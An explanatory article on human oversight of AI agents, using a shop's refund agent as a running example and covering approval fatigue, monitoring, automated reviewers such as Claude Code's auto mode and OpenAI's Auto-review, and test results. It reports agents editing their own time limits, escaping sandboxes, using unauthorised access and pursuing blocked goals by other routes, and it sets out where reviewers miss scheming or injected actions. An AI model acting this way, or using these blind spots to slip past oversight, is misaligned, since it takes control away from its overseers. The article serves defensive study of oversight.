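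Liu and colleagues rate whole agents instead, and they give a system of several agents the highest tier assigned to any of them. These ratings may help a company decide which systems to examine most closely before deployment, but not which of an agent's actions should wait for a person.

### What four companies recommend

In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for advice on securing AI agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviewed more than 80 of the replies and found that several companies, including ServiceNow, Intuit and Okta, wanted human oversight to increase with the stakes. The electronic-signature company Docusign gave the example of a $1 million renewal that goes ahead without a checkpoint.

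Microsoft, Anthropic, Perplexity and Amazon Web Services (AWS) all favour sending only a few actions to a person for review. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Perplexity warned that frequent prompts tire users until they approve without reading. It suggested that users set a risk threshold and that the agent ask only about actions it estimates to be above that threshold.

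Anthropic argued that requiring a person to approve every action loses much of the efficiency of using an agent, and "the person might as well do the task directly". It would rather have people review plans, which its users reject 39% of the time, and have agents ask when they are unsure and flag actions that are hard to undo. Its model Claude stops to check what the user wants in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, more than twice its rate on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always stop at the right moments, and would keep approval of individual actions where that is still useful.

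AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends that a person make the final decision on high-consequence operations, such as starting a financial transaction or changing valuable live data. It warns against requiring approval for routine, low-risk actions, because the volume of requests leads people to approve by reflex and shifts liability to reviewers "who have been placed in a position to fail". It recommends dropping the approval requirement for a type of operation only after records show that the agent's recommendations, the reviewers' decisions and the results consistently agree. The results matter most, because a reviewer who approves everything will agree with the agent even when it is wrong.

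All four companies sell agents or the services that run them, and frequent interruptions make those products less attractive, though their advice fits the evidence on fatigue. They differ more on who should decide when to ask. A threshold on estimated risk is only as reliable as the estimate, and an agent that has misunderstood a request or is following an attacker's instructions may rate a dangerous action as safe. For this reason, AWS wants fixed controls outside the agent, and Perplexity calls for at least one layer of rules that doesn't rely on a language model's reasoning. The shop's $200 limit is such a rule. The agent can send the clerk additional cases when it is unsure, but it shouldn't be able to skip any that the rule requires her to review.

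Fixed rules also depend on correct labels. According to OpenAI, Codex always requires approval before it uses an outside tool labeled "destructive". If the tool's maker forgot the label, that rule won't apply. A deployer should check the labels on any tool that can delete data or move money.

### When every action should wait

For some work, a person should review every action. An agent that sends payments to suppliers might make 20 a day, averaging $50,000. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, a review costs $1, and the reviewer catches only 13.6% of the errors, approval still pays for itself on any payment above about $7,400. At $50,000, the company could spend almost $7 on each review and still come out ahead, so it can afford to have someone check the bank details against the original contract.

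Turan's cost table supports the same conclusion. If missing a dangerous action is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 50 times, escalation is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 0.1%. Few scoring systems can be certain that an unusual action falls below that threshold. When people also disagree about which actions are risky, asking about every action avoids having to sort them.

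Reviewers tire when each has too many requests, so a company can prevent fatigue by hiring more of them. In Turan's model, five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could check all 125 actions without tiring, and no dangerous action would get through. Real reviewers would miss some, but full review fails in the model because there are too few reviewers. Paying five salaries may be worthwhile where one mistake could ruin the company.

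The reviewers still need enough time and information to find the error. An action that nobody could survive or reverse needs more than one approval. The supplier-payment agent could require two people to approve any new bank account, each deciding before seeing the other's answer. It should not have permission to empty the company's main account.

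## Letting the agent run while a person watches

When holding every action for approval is impractical, a company can let the agent act while a person watches. Under the vendor's settings, the refund agent issues goodwill vouchers this way, and the clerk has ten minutes to cancel each one. She needs to act only when a voucher is wrong, but the protection depends entirely on her cancelling it in time.

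### Four steps before the harm is complete

To stop a bad action, the clerk has to notice it, understand that it is wrong, decide to step in, and stop it. She can prevent the harm only if

notice + understand + decide + stop < time until the harm is complete

Suppose she needs two minutes to open the order and work out why the agent offered a voucher, 30 seconds to decide, and ten seconds to cancel. That totals 2 minutes 40 seconds, which leaves her 7 minutes 20 seconds to notice the voucher. If she looks at the queue every five minutes, she can catch any single voucher in time. If she is busy with large refunds and looks every 20 minutes, she sees only about 37% of the vouchers early enough to cancel them, even though the settings are the same.

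The table applies the same invented times to other actions and assumes that she is already looking at the screen when the action starts.

| What the agent does | Time until the harm is complete | What she can stop in 2 minutes 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a replacement to a new address, with parcels held until evening | Hours | The whole action |
| Issues a voucher | 10 minutes | The whole action |
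| Pays a backlog of 300 refunds, one every two seconds | 10 minutes for all 300 | The last 220 payments |
| Pays one refund at once | About a second | Nothing |

The last row is human-on-the-loop in name only. In the backlog row, the agent has sent 80 payments before she presses the button, which is $3,200 if they average $40. The shop could slow the agent to one payment every 30 seconds, so that it sent only about five in the same time. Clearing the backlog would then take two and a half hours instead of ten minutes, but the clerk would probably have taken days.

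Understanding is often the slowest step. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The agents were asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read it, and by then the agents would probably have moved on to something else.

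Stopping an agent can also fail. In 2024 Sakana AI tested a system for automating research and gave its experiments a time limit. When experiments ran over, the system tried to extend the limit by editing the code instead of making the experiments faster. A time limit or stop button is reliable only if the agent has no permission to change it.

### What a watcher needs

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test how well coding agents perform ordinary lab tasks. They conclude that effective oversight has four conditions:

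- **Knowledge:** the person understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the person can see and interpret its steps as well as its results.
- **Control:** the person can limit its tools, data and courses of action.
- **Intervention:** the person can pause, redirect or reverse its work in time.

Intervention depends on the other three conditions. But in the systems Passi and Singh observed, the builders mostly provided ways to intervene, and sometimes control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of what the agent has done. A clerk who has a "Cancel" button but can't see the customer's earlier claims can intervene, but has little basis for choosing one voucher over another.

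The report also divides oversight into three practices, according to when the person does the work:

| Practice | When it happens | Example in the shop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Before the agent starts | Cap each payment, and tell the agent which products have a known fault | Someone must foresee what could go wrong |
| Real-time monitoring | While the agent runs | Watch the voucher queue | The clerk must interpret changing information before a deadline |
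| Post-hoc auditing | After the agent finishes | Read yesterday's log | Some of the damage may be permanent |

One of the laboratory's tasks shows why checking results isn't enough. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly, then averaged across the flies. Instead it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The team found the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's method. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a different fly, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer.

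In another task, the agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher checked the labels with a quick plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they don't, an earlier step in the analysis went wrong. However, numbering starts at zero in the programming language Python and at one in MATLAB, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The plot wouldn't reveal this error, because the code would still run and the legs would still alternate.

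Passi and Singh recommend that builders show people a few cues that reveal a failure while there is still time to act, rather than everything the agent does. For the shop, a useful cue might be each product's refunds in the past hour compared with a normal hour. If the agent had wrongly marked every coffee machine as faulty, the clerk could see the jump in refunds without reading any claims. Like the plot of the fly's legs, this cue would miss smaller errors, such as one refund to the wrong customer.

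The laboratory team runs its agents on prepared tasks and examines the results and logs afterward rather than watching continuously, so the fieldwork is better evidence about auditing than about live monitoring. But if specialists can overlook these errors when reviewing finished work, a clerk with a ten-minute deadline is unlikely to catch them more easily.

### Why confident reviewers miss defects

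*Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake and colleagues, examined the step of understanding in more detail. Participants fixed only 39% of the hidden defects and were usually confident about the ones they missed. In each task, the participant asked a coding agent to write one function, which the agent put straight into the file. The participant could read, run or edit the code, or question the agent. The code also had to pass an automatic check, which the instructions warned covered only basic functionality.

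In one task, which could have come from the shop, the code had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the mistake, because the total should be zero. Nine of the 12 people who faced this defect fixed it. In another task, the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back, and only one of 12 people fixed it. An average catch rate can therefore hide large differences between kinds of error.

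Few participants simply accepted the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in the 71 attempts that involved a hidden defect:

| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Went beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The biggest drop came after the first row. In 23 attempts, the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, the participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

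This helps explain why confidence was a poor guide. A passing check and plausible code look the same whether or not there is a hidden defect, so people who relied on them had no reason to feel less sure when they missed one. In the first half of the study, average confidence was 4.30 out of 5 when participants fixed the defect and 4.12 when they missed it. Participants then saw how their first three solutions had done, and in the second half the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence barely changed. The feedback may have improved their checking, but practice may have too.

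Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Because people use such scales differently, the ratings were useful mainly for comparing a person's work with their own usual standard. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes) than on those where they missed it (5.8 minutes), though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it. A manager could look for days when a clerk is much quicker than usual, but should not rank clerks by how thorough they say they are.

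The participants checked short, finished pieces of code, and nothing got worse while they thought. Someone watching a live agent has to do the same reasoning under time pressure.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

When people supervising an automated system have to take over, they often act more slowly or less well than people who have been doing the work themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. She noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in quickly lacks that preparation and must act on very little information.

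Bainbridge also argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. She cited experiments from 1950, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020). The refund clerk's shift is much longer than that, and most of the vouchers on her screen are harmless.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, software that imitates a specialist's decisions. When the system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do. How much control people had during the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from working through the information to passively receiving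 it.

A more recent experiment measured the delay. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft that might come too close, and the student decided whether to act. For the other half, the software moved the aircraft itself. In both groups, the software missed six of 30 conflicts.

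Students with the more automated version resolved about as many of the conflicts it missed as the other group did, but took 12.1 seconds longer to do so. Twelve seconds would hardly matter for a voucher with a ten-minute window, but it would let through six more payments from the refund backlog. In both groups, students were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload was higher than usual for them. This is a reason not to give the clerk a queue to watch while she is approving large refunds.

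The broadest evidence comes from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. In it, more automation went with better routine performance but worse performance after the automation failed. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average rank correlation with the degree of automation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for taking over after a failure. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) defends the meta-analysis against its critics and calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

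The trade-off looked stronger in six experiments comparing software that only analyses information with software that also selects an action, as AI agents do. The correlations in those experiments were +0.68 and −0.90, but the −0.90 is weak evidence because only two of the six measured how people took over after a failure. The meta-analysis also found no level of automation below which the benefits came without the drawbacks, which is evidence against a general rule that a middle level is best.

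Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubt that the effect exists outside simple laboratory tasks. They tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. As automation increased, the crews' awareness of the situation improved, and their performance after a failure did not get measurably worse. Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one may not predict what happens in the other.

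Wickens and colleagues reply that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed, but the software helping the crews kept working, and good software should help people deal with a broken valve. They add that the study may have had too few crews to detect a difference, and that the crews' own ratings did suggest an out-of-the-loop problem. The objection about the valve is persuasive, but it leaves the lumberjack effect without a proper test among experts doing complex work. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open.

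It is also unclear how far these findings apply to AI agents. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, point out that generative AI automates all four stages of a task at once, for untrained people and on any subject. They say researchers have shown the classic effects only in trained operators doing bounded tasks. The difference in training may be smaller than it sounds, because most of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students. A refund clerk, who handles one kind of case all day, is closer to the people in those experiments than someone who asks a general-purpose agent to plan a holiday and file a tax return.

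### Partly automated driving

Cars are a test case for whether a middle level of automation can be worse than either end. The car industry rates automation from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car does. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed in some conditions, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. This makes level 2 a form of human-on-the-loop control in which the person has very little time to intervene.

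*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. With a level 2 system on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as using a phone, than when driving manually. Their mental workload did not differ significantly on average, but individual studies disagreed. Some found that supervising the car was less work than driving it, and at least one found that it was more.

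This doesn't show that level 2 is more dangerous than driving by hand. Vasta and Biondi compared attention and workload, not crash rates, and a car that stays in its lane may prevent more crashes than distracted drivers cause. They also left out cars that need no supervision, so their results cannot rank the middle against both ends. Invented figures show what the ranking would depend on:

| Arrangement over the same distance | Calculation | Crashes |
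|---|---|---|
| A person drives by hand | 2 | 2 |
| The car drives and meets 10 situations it can't handle; an attentive driver rescues 90% | 10 × (1 − 0.9) | 1 |
| The same car, with a distracted driver who rescues 60% | 10 × (1 − 0.6) | 4 |
| A better car meets one such situation and has no driver | 1 | 1 |

With these figures, the middle level is worse than both manual driving and the driverless car if the driver rescues fewer than 80% of the situations. But removing the distracted driver from the same car would be even worse, resulting in ten crashes. Manual driving can be safer than the middle level because the driver pays more attention, and the driverless car can be safer because it needs less help.

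The shop's manager should make the same comparison to judge whether watching works. Besides counting the bad vouchers the clerk cancels, the manager should ask how many she would issue if she wrote them all herself, and how many a more reliable agent would issue with nobody watching.

### One person watching several agents

A company that lets agents run will often want one person to watch several of them. In research on human–robot interaction, the number of robots that one person can manage is the fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it working well again:

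fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The 1 stands for the robot the person is dealing with while the others run. Suppose the shop has several refund agents, and each can work for 12 minutes before it needs three minutes of the clerk's time. Her fan-out is 12 / 3 + 1 = 5. If she also needs a minute to remember what each agent was doing, the interaction time rises to four minutes and the fan-out falls to 4.

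These figures are upper limits, because the formula assumes the agents need her one after another. With five agents and three-minute interactions, she has no spare time. If the agents need her at random moments and the interactions vary in length, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about 3.7 minutes before she turns to an agent. With three agents, the wait falls to about 1.4 minutes. A deployer who wants quick intervention should give each person fewer agents than the formula allows.

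Neglect time is also harder to judge for an AI agent than for a robot that gets stuck and stops, because an agent that has misread the stock record may keep paying refunds and look normal. It is safer to define neglect time as how long the agent could go wrong before the loss became unacceptable. If the shop will tolerate losing $200, and the agent can pay $40 every two seconds, that time is ten seconds. With a three-minute interaction, the formula gives a fan-out of 1.06, or about one agent, but she can't keep even that one within the limit, because it would pay out $3,600 during the three minutes she needs to stop it. The formula never gives a result below 1, so a deployer should first check that one person can stop one agent in time.

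The shop can lengthen the neglect time by holding every payment for an hour. The clerk could then leave each agent alone for up to 57 minutes and still have three minutes to check its queue before any money left. By the formula, she could watch 20 agents, but she would spend her whole shift checking them.

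## Running an agent with no person approving its actions

If a clerk has to spend her whole shift checking 20 agents, the agents save the shop very little work. Suppose the manager instead lets the refund agent run overnight, when nobody is there to approve or stop what it does. The human is then out of the loop for every action, and the shop depends on safeguards it set up beforehand.

### What takes the person's place

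Five kinds of safeguard can each replace part of the human approver's work. The table gives a possible example of each for the refund agent and shows which terms of the expected-harm formula it changes.

| Safeguard | The refund agent at night | What it changes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent can reach the order records and the refund tool, and nothing else | Fewer harmful actions are possible (p), and the worst ones are smaller (S) | Harm inside the boundary |
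| Fixed prohibition | The payment system refuses any refund above $200 or to a card that didn't pay for the order | The same two terms | Anything nobody thought to prohibit |
| Automated reviewer | A second AI model approves or blocks each remaining refund | The catch rate (c) | Harmful actions that look ordinary |
| Backups and delays | Payments wait until 9 a.m., and the shop keeps a copy of yesterday's stock record | The share of harm that someone undoes (m) | Errors that nobody notices in time |
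| Stop rule | The agent stops after three refusals in a row | The number of actions (N) | Harm that the reviewer never refuses |

Suppose, with invented figures, that the night's work would include ten harmful actions. If the sandbox and the prohibitions make four of them impossible, the reviewer stops 89% of the other six, and the shop undoes half of the rest, about 0.33 harmful actions take full effect. This estimate assumes the safeguards fail independently, but a single error in the stock record could get bad refunds past both the reviewer and the person who checks in the morning.

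A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, separates supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can reach. An agent can't leak a password that never enters its sandbox, whether the threat is a careless user, an attacker or the agent's own initiative. Sandboxing also saves people work. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about most actions inside the boundary.

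A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the commands the agent runs, but according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, it doesn't cover the agent's file tools or its connections to outside services. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) released prototypes that run every command in a separate Linux system, which can reach only the folders and internet addresses the user has allowed.

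People can also set up the boundary wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which a supposedly offline test environment was connected to the internet and Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Even a correct list of approved addresses can allow too much, because it permits everything the agent can do at each address. If the shop lets its agent contact the payment provider to send refunds, it should check whether the same connection lets the agent add new bank accounts. Isolation may also prevent a company's security software from monitoring what the agent does inside.

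Some prohibitions are firmer than others. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a "deny" rule blocks a matching action before the automated reviewer considers it, even if the user has asked for it. The reviewer also has its own rules, written in ordinary English. Some are absolute, while others don't apply if the user has asked for that exact action. An employee can add an exception that overrides one of the company's softer rules, so a company should use a deny rule for anything that must never happen. Telling the agent "don't pay anyone until I'm back" is weaker still, because the reviewer rereads that instruction from the conversation each time and can lose it when the software shortens a long conversation.

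### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode is the setting in which an automated reviewer takes over approvals from Claude Code's user. In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, an action goes through up to four steps:

1. The software checks a list of safe tools, such as those that only read or search files, and any rules the user has set. A narrow rule, such as one that allows a particular code formatter, lets the action run. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
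2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without review. Developers usually keep such files under version control, which stores earlier versions, so they can inspect a change later and reverse it.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The filter is an AI model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
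4. If the filter flags the action, the model looks at it again and reasons through the case before deciding. The action runs if this slower check clears it.

The reviewer has to decide what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it. An action isn't authorised just because it helps with the task. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block the deletion, because the job might belong to someone else. A refund agent could make the same mistake by refunding whichever order looks most like the one in a complaint.

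A separate check scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and command output. If something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the software adds a warning before the agent sees it. When an agent hands work to a second agent, the reviewer checks the instructions, because they would look like the user's orders to the second agent. When the work comes back, the reviewer checks the second agent's actions again.

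### Why the reviewer doesn't see the agent's arguments

Auto mode's reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own messages or the results of its actions. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. The reviewer can block an attempt to send passwords to an unknown website without seeing what prompted the attempt.

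Anthropic also tested a design that showed the reviewer the agent's messages and the results, and the reviewer did worse on cases where an agent had gone too far. When the reviewer saw only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A drawback of the design Anthropic chose is that if an agent tries to delete a job by number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or made it up.

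That drawback would be greater for refunds. The agent reads the evidence for a refund as results containing the customer's message, the photograph and the order record. A reviewer that sees only "refund $180 to this card" can check the amount against a limit, but not whether the tank was cracked. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the product's documentation as of September 2026, describes a partial remedy: a company's own software can attach a trusted note to a result for the reviewer to read. The shop could use such a note to pass on the price and the original card number directly from its database. The reviewer still wouldn't see the customer's account of what happened, so it wouldn't be judging the claim itself.

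### How often auto mode is wrong

In March Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions:

| Test set | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower check together |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Blocked 8.5% of harmless actions | Blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

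The slower check cut wrong refusals from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000, but it also cleared some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. A company that cared more about safety than avoiding interruptions could keep the filter's stricter decisions, but its agents would be wrongly refused about 20 times as often.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those actions came from real work. It amounts to about nine of the 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action.

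Wrong refusals can outnumber right ones even when the reviewer rarely refuses a harmless action. If ten of 10,000 actions are harmful, a reviewer with these error rates stops about eight of them and also refuses about 40 harmless ones, so about five in six refusals are mistakes. The manager should expect this, and shouldn't conclude that the reviewer is useless or start overriding it by habit.

By August, Anthropic had stopped auto mode from approving the sending of code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic had also given the reviewer information on whether a destination is public or private and whether a command would throw away unsaved work. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared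 the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. These attacks were deliberately malicious actions, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17%. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, and its August announcement gives no new result for the 52 real cases.

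### Three refusals in a row, or 20 in all

When the reviewer blocks an action, the session continues, and the agent is told to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. In one session at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the attempt, and the user was asked what to do next.

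Auto mode pauses after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the reviewer wrongly refused 0.4% of actions and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly refuse three in a row only about once in 16 million sets of three. Three refusals in a row therefore almost certainly have a common cause. The agent may keep pursuing something the user wouldn't want, but Anthropic says that more often the reviewer lacks information about the systems at the user's company.

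The limit of 20 is less informative in a long session, because at the same error rate an agent would reach it after about 5,000 harmless actions. The refund agent takes 6,000 actions a day, so it could reach the limit before the day was over without doing anything wrong. A shop writing its own rule might do better to count refusals within the last hour.

An agent's behavior when there is nobody to ask matters most for overnight work. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. By September, it kept working without running the blocked action. According to newer Anthropic documentation, Claude Code also denies an action if the company's servers return no verdict on it. Blocked actions therefore still do no harm, but an agent that has misunderstood its task can keep looking for actions that the reviewer will approve. A deployer that wants the run to end has to arrange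 that separately.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

With Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, Codex's requests to cross its sandbox boundary go to a separate AI agent instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
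|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied by the reviewer | 7 |
| Denied, after which Codex continued in a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of three. Trębacz and colleagues note that the proportions depend on the work and the sandbox. The illustration leaves out how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes, which matters more for safety than the number of denials.

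In tests by Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved themselves. This is good evidence that it rarely blocks requests people would allow, but weaker evidence of safety, because people who approve by reflex also approve bad requests. The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases of an overeager agent, which included weakening security settings and taking irreversible steps. It denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases in three main categories, but 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering. The researchers consider most of the additional cases it missed too minor to block.

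| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reads and edits inside the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| Overreaching actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones (March 2026) | 9.7% of artificial ones (April 2026) |
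| When it interrupts the agent | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

The miss rates don't show that Auto-review is the better reviewer, because Auto mode also did much better on artificial cases than on real ones, missing 5.7% of the artificial data leaks. OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about what a reviewer should see. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its reviewer can look up missing information, though it rarely does. That would help with a refund claim, where the facts are in the records, but it exposes the reviewer to text that Anthropic withholds from its own reviewer. No published test isolates the effect of this choice.

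OpenAI's rule of ten refusals in the last 50 reviews suits long sessions better than a running total of refusals. In the illustration, the reviewer refused about 1% of requests, so ten in 50, or 20%, would clearly indicate trouble even after days of work.

Trębacz and colleagues state several limits of auto-review. It does not guarantee security, and human and AI testers sometimes got it to approve commands that should have gone to the user. It also does not defend against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed. An honest mistake inside the sandbox would also go unreviewed. If the refund agent's sandbox contained the only copy of the customer database, the agent could delete it without making a request.

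### Tests from July and November 2026

The Trajectory Labs prompt-injection test is the most direct comparison of automated review with unrestricted operation. It used 72 scenarios, each tried ten times, and the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or data theft.

| Models | Attacks that succeeded with no reviewer | With the product's automated reviewer |
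|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

Auto-review cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%. Against the Claude models, only about two of 2,160 attempts (0.09%) succeeded, so the reviewer had almost nothing left to prevent. The test is therefore good evidence that the Claude models resisted these attacks, but very weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

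The attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, which may have made them less effective against OpenAI's models. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser, without the protections built into either company's browser product. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the Codex figures may already have been out of date in August.

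Attacks could still succeed even though none did in this test. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with about 4% of similar scenarios producing a success within ten tries. Real attackers can also learn from their failures. In another test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

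Anthropic has tested more recent models for a different danger, sandbox escape. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report on the results, the newest models went on to use what they found in 0.6% to 1.6% of cases without good reason to think they were allowed to. The earlier Mythos 5 did so in 25.8% of cases.

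The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. Simple instructions that described the sandbox and its rules, and told the agent to stop and report when it lacked access, cut attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that auto mode blocked 96% to 100% of the unauthorised uses when Anthropic replayed the recorded sessions. Anthropic had also used Siren to tune auto mode, so auto mode might do worse on situations it wasn't tuned for. The scenarios were designed to tempt the agents, so none of these figures is a rate for ordinary work. Siren covers only Claude models, so it can't update the July figures for Codex.

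The easiest lesson for the shop to apply is to tell the refund agent what it may not access or change and what to do when it gets stuck. If the agent can't open an order, it should leave a note for the clerk rather than look for another way to open it.

### Is this still human oversight?

With auto mode or Auto-review on, people decide what the agent can reach, which actions the software must refuse and which it must send to a person. They also learn of some refusals. But no person judges ordinary actions before they happen, so by the do-nothing test the human is out of the loop for them. OpenAI uses the phrase "without synchronous human oversight" for this arrangement in the title of its article.

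There is still a good case for counting this as oversight. People make the general decisions, and they can make them calmly and in advance. An automated reviewer applies the policy to the 6,000th action as strictly as to the first, whereas Anthropic's human testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. It also leaves people with few enough cases to examine properly. A developer can spend ten minutes on each of three requests, but not on each of 720. The Dagstuhl researchers define oversight as effective when it reduces harm, and by that definition a good policy and a good reviewer may provide more effective oversight than a tired person approving each action.

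The argument against using a model as the reviewer is that people learn only about the actions it refuses. A harmful action that it approves looks like any other approval, so the person in charge may see a few refusals and feel reassured while harmful actions go unnoticed. A written policy also covers only what its author thought of. A clerk might notice that five customers have sent the same photograph of a cracked tank, even though no rule mentions photographs. The agent and the reviewer may also make the same mistakes when both run on one company's models, as they do in both of these products.

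Responsibility also becomes harder to place, because the shop can blame the reviewer and the vendor can reply that the policy was the shop's.

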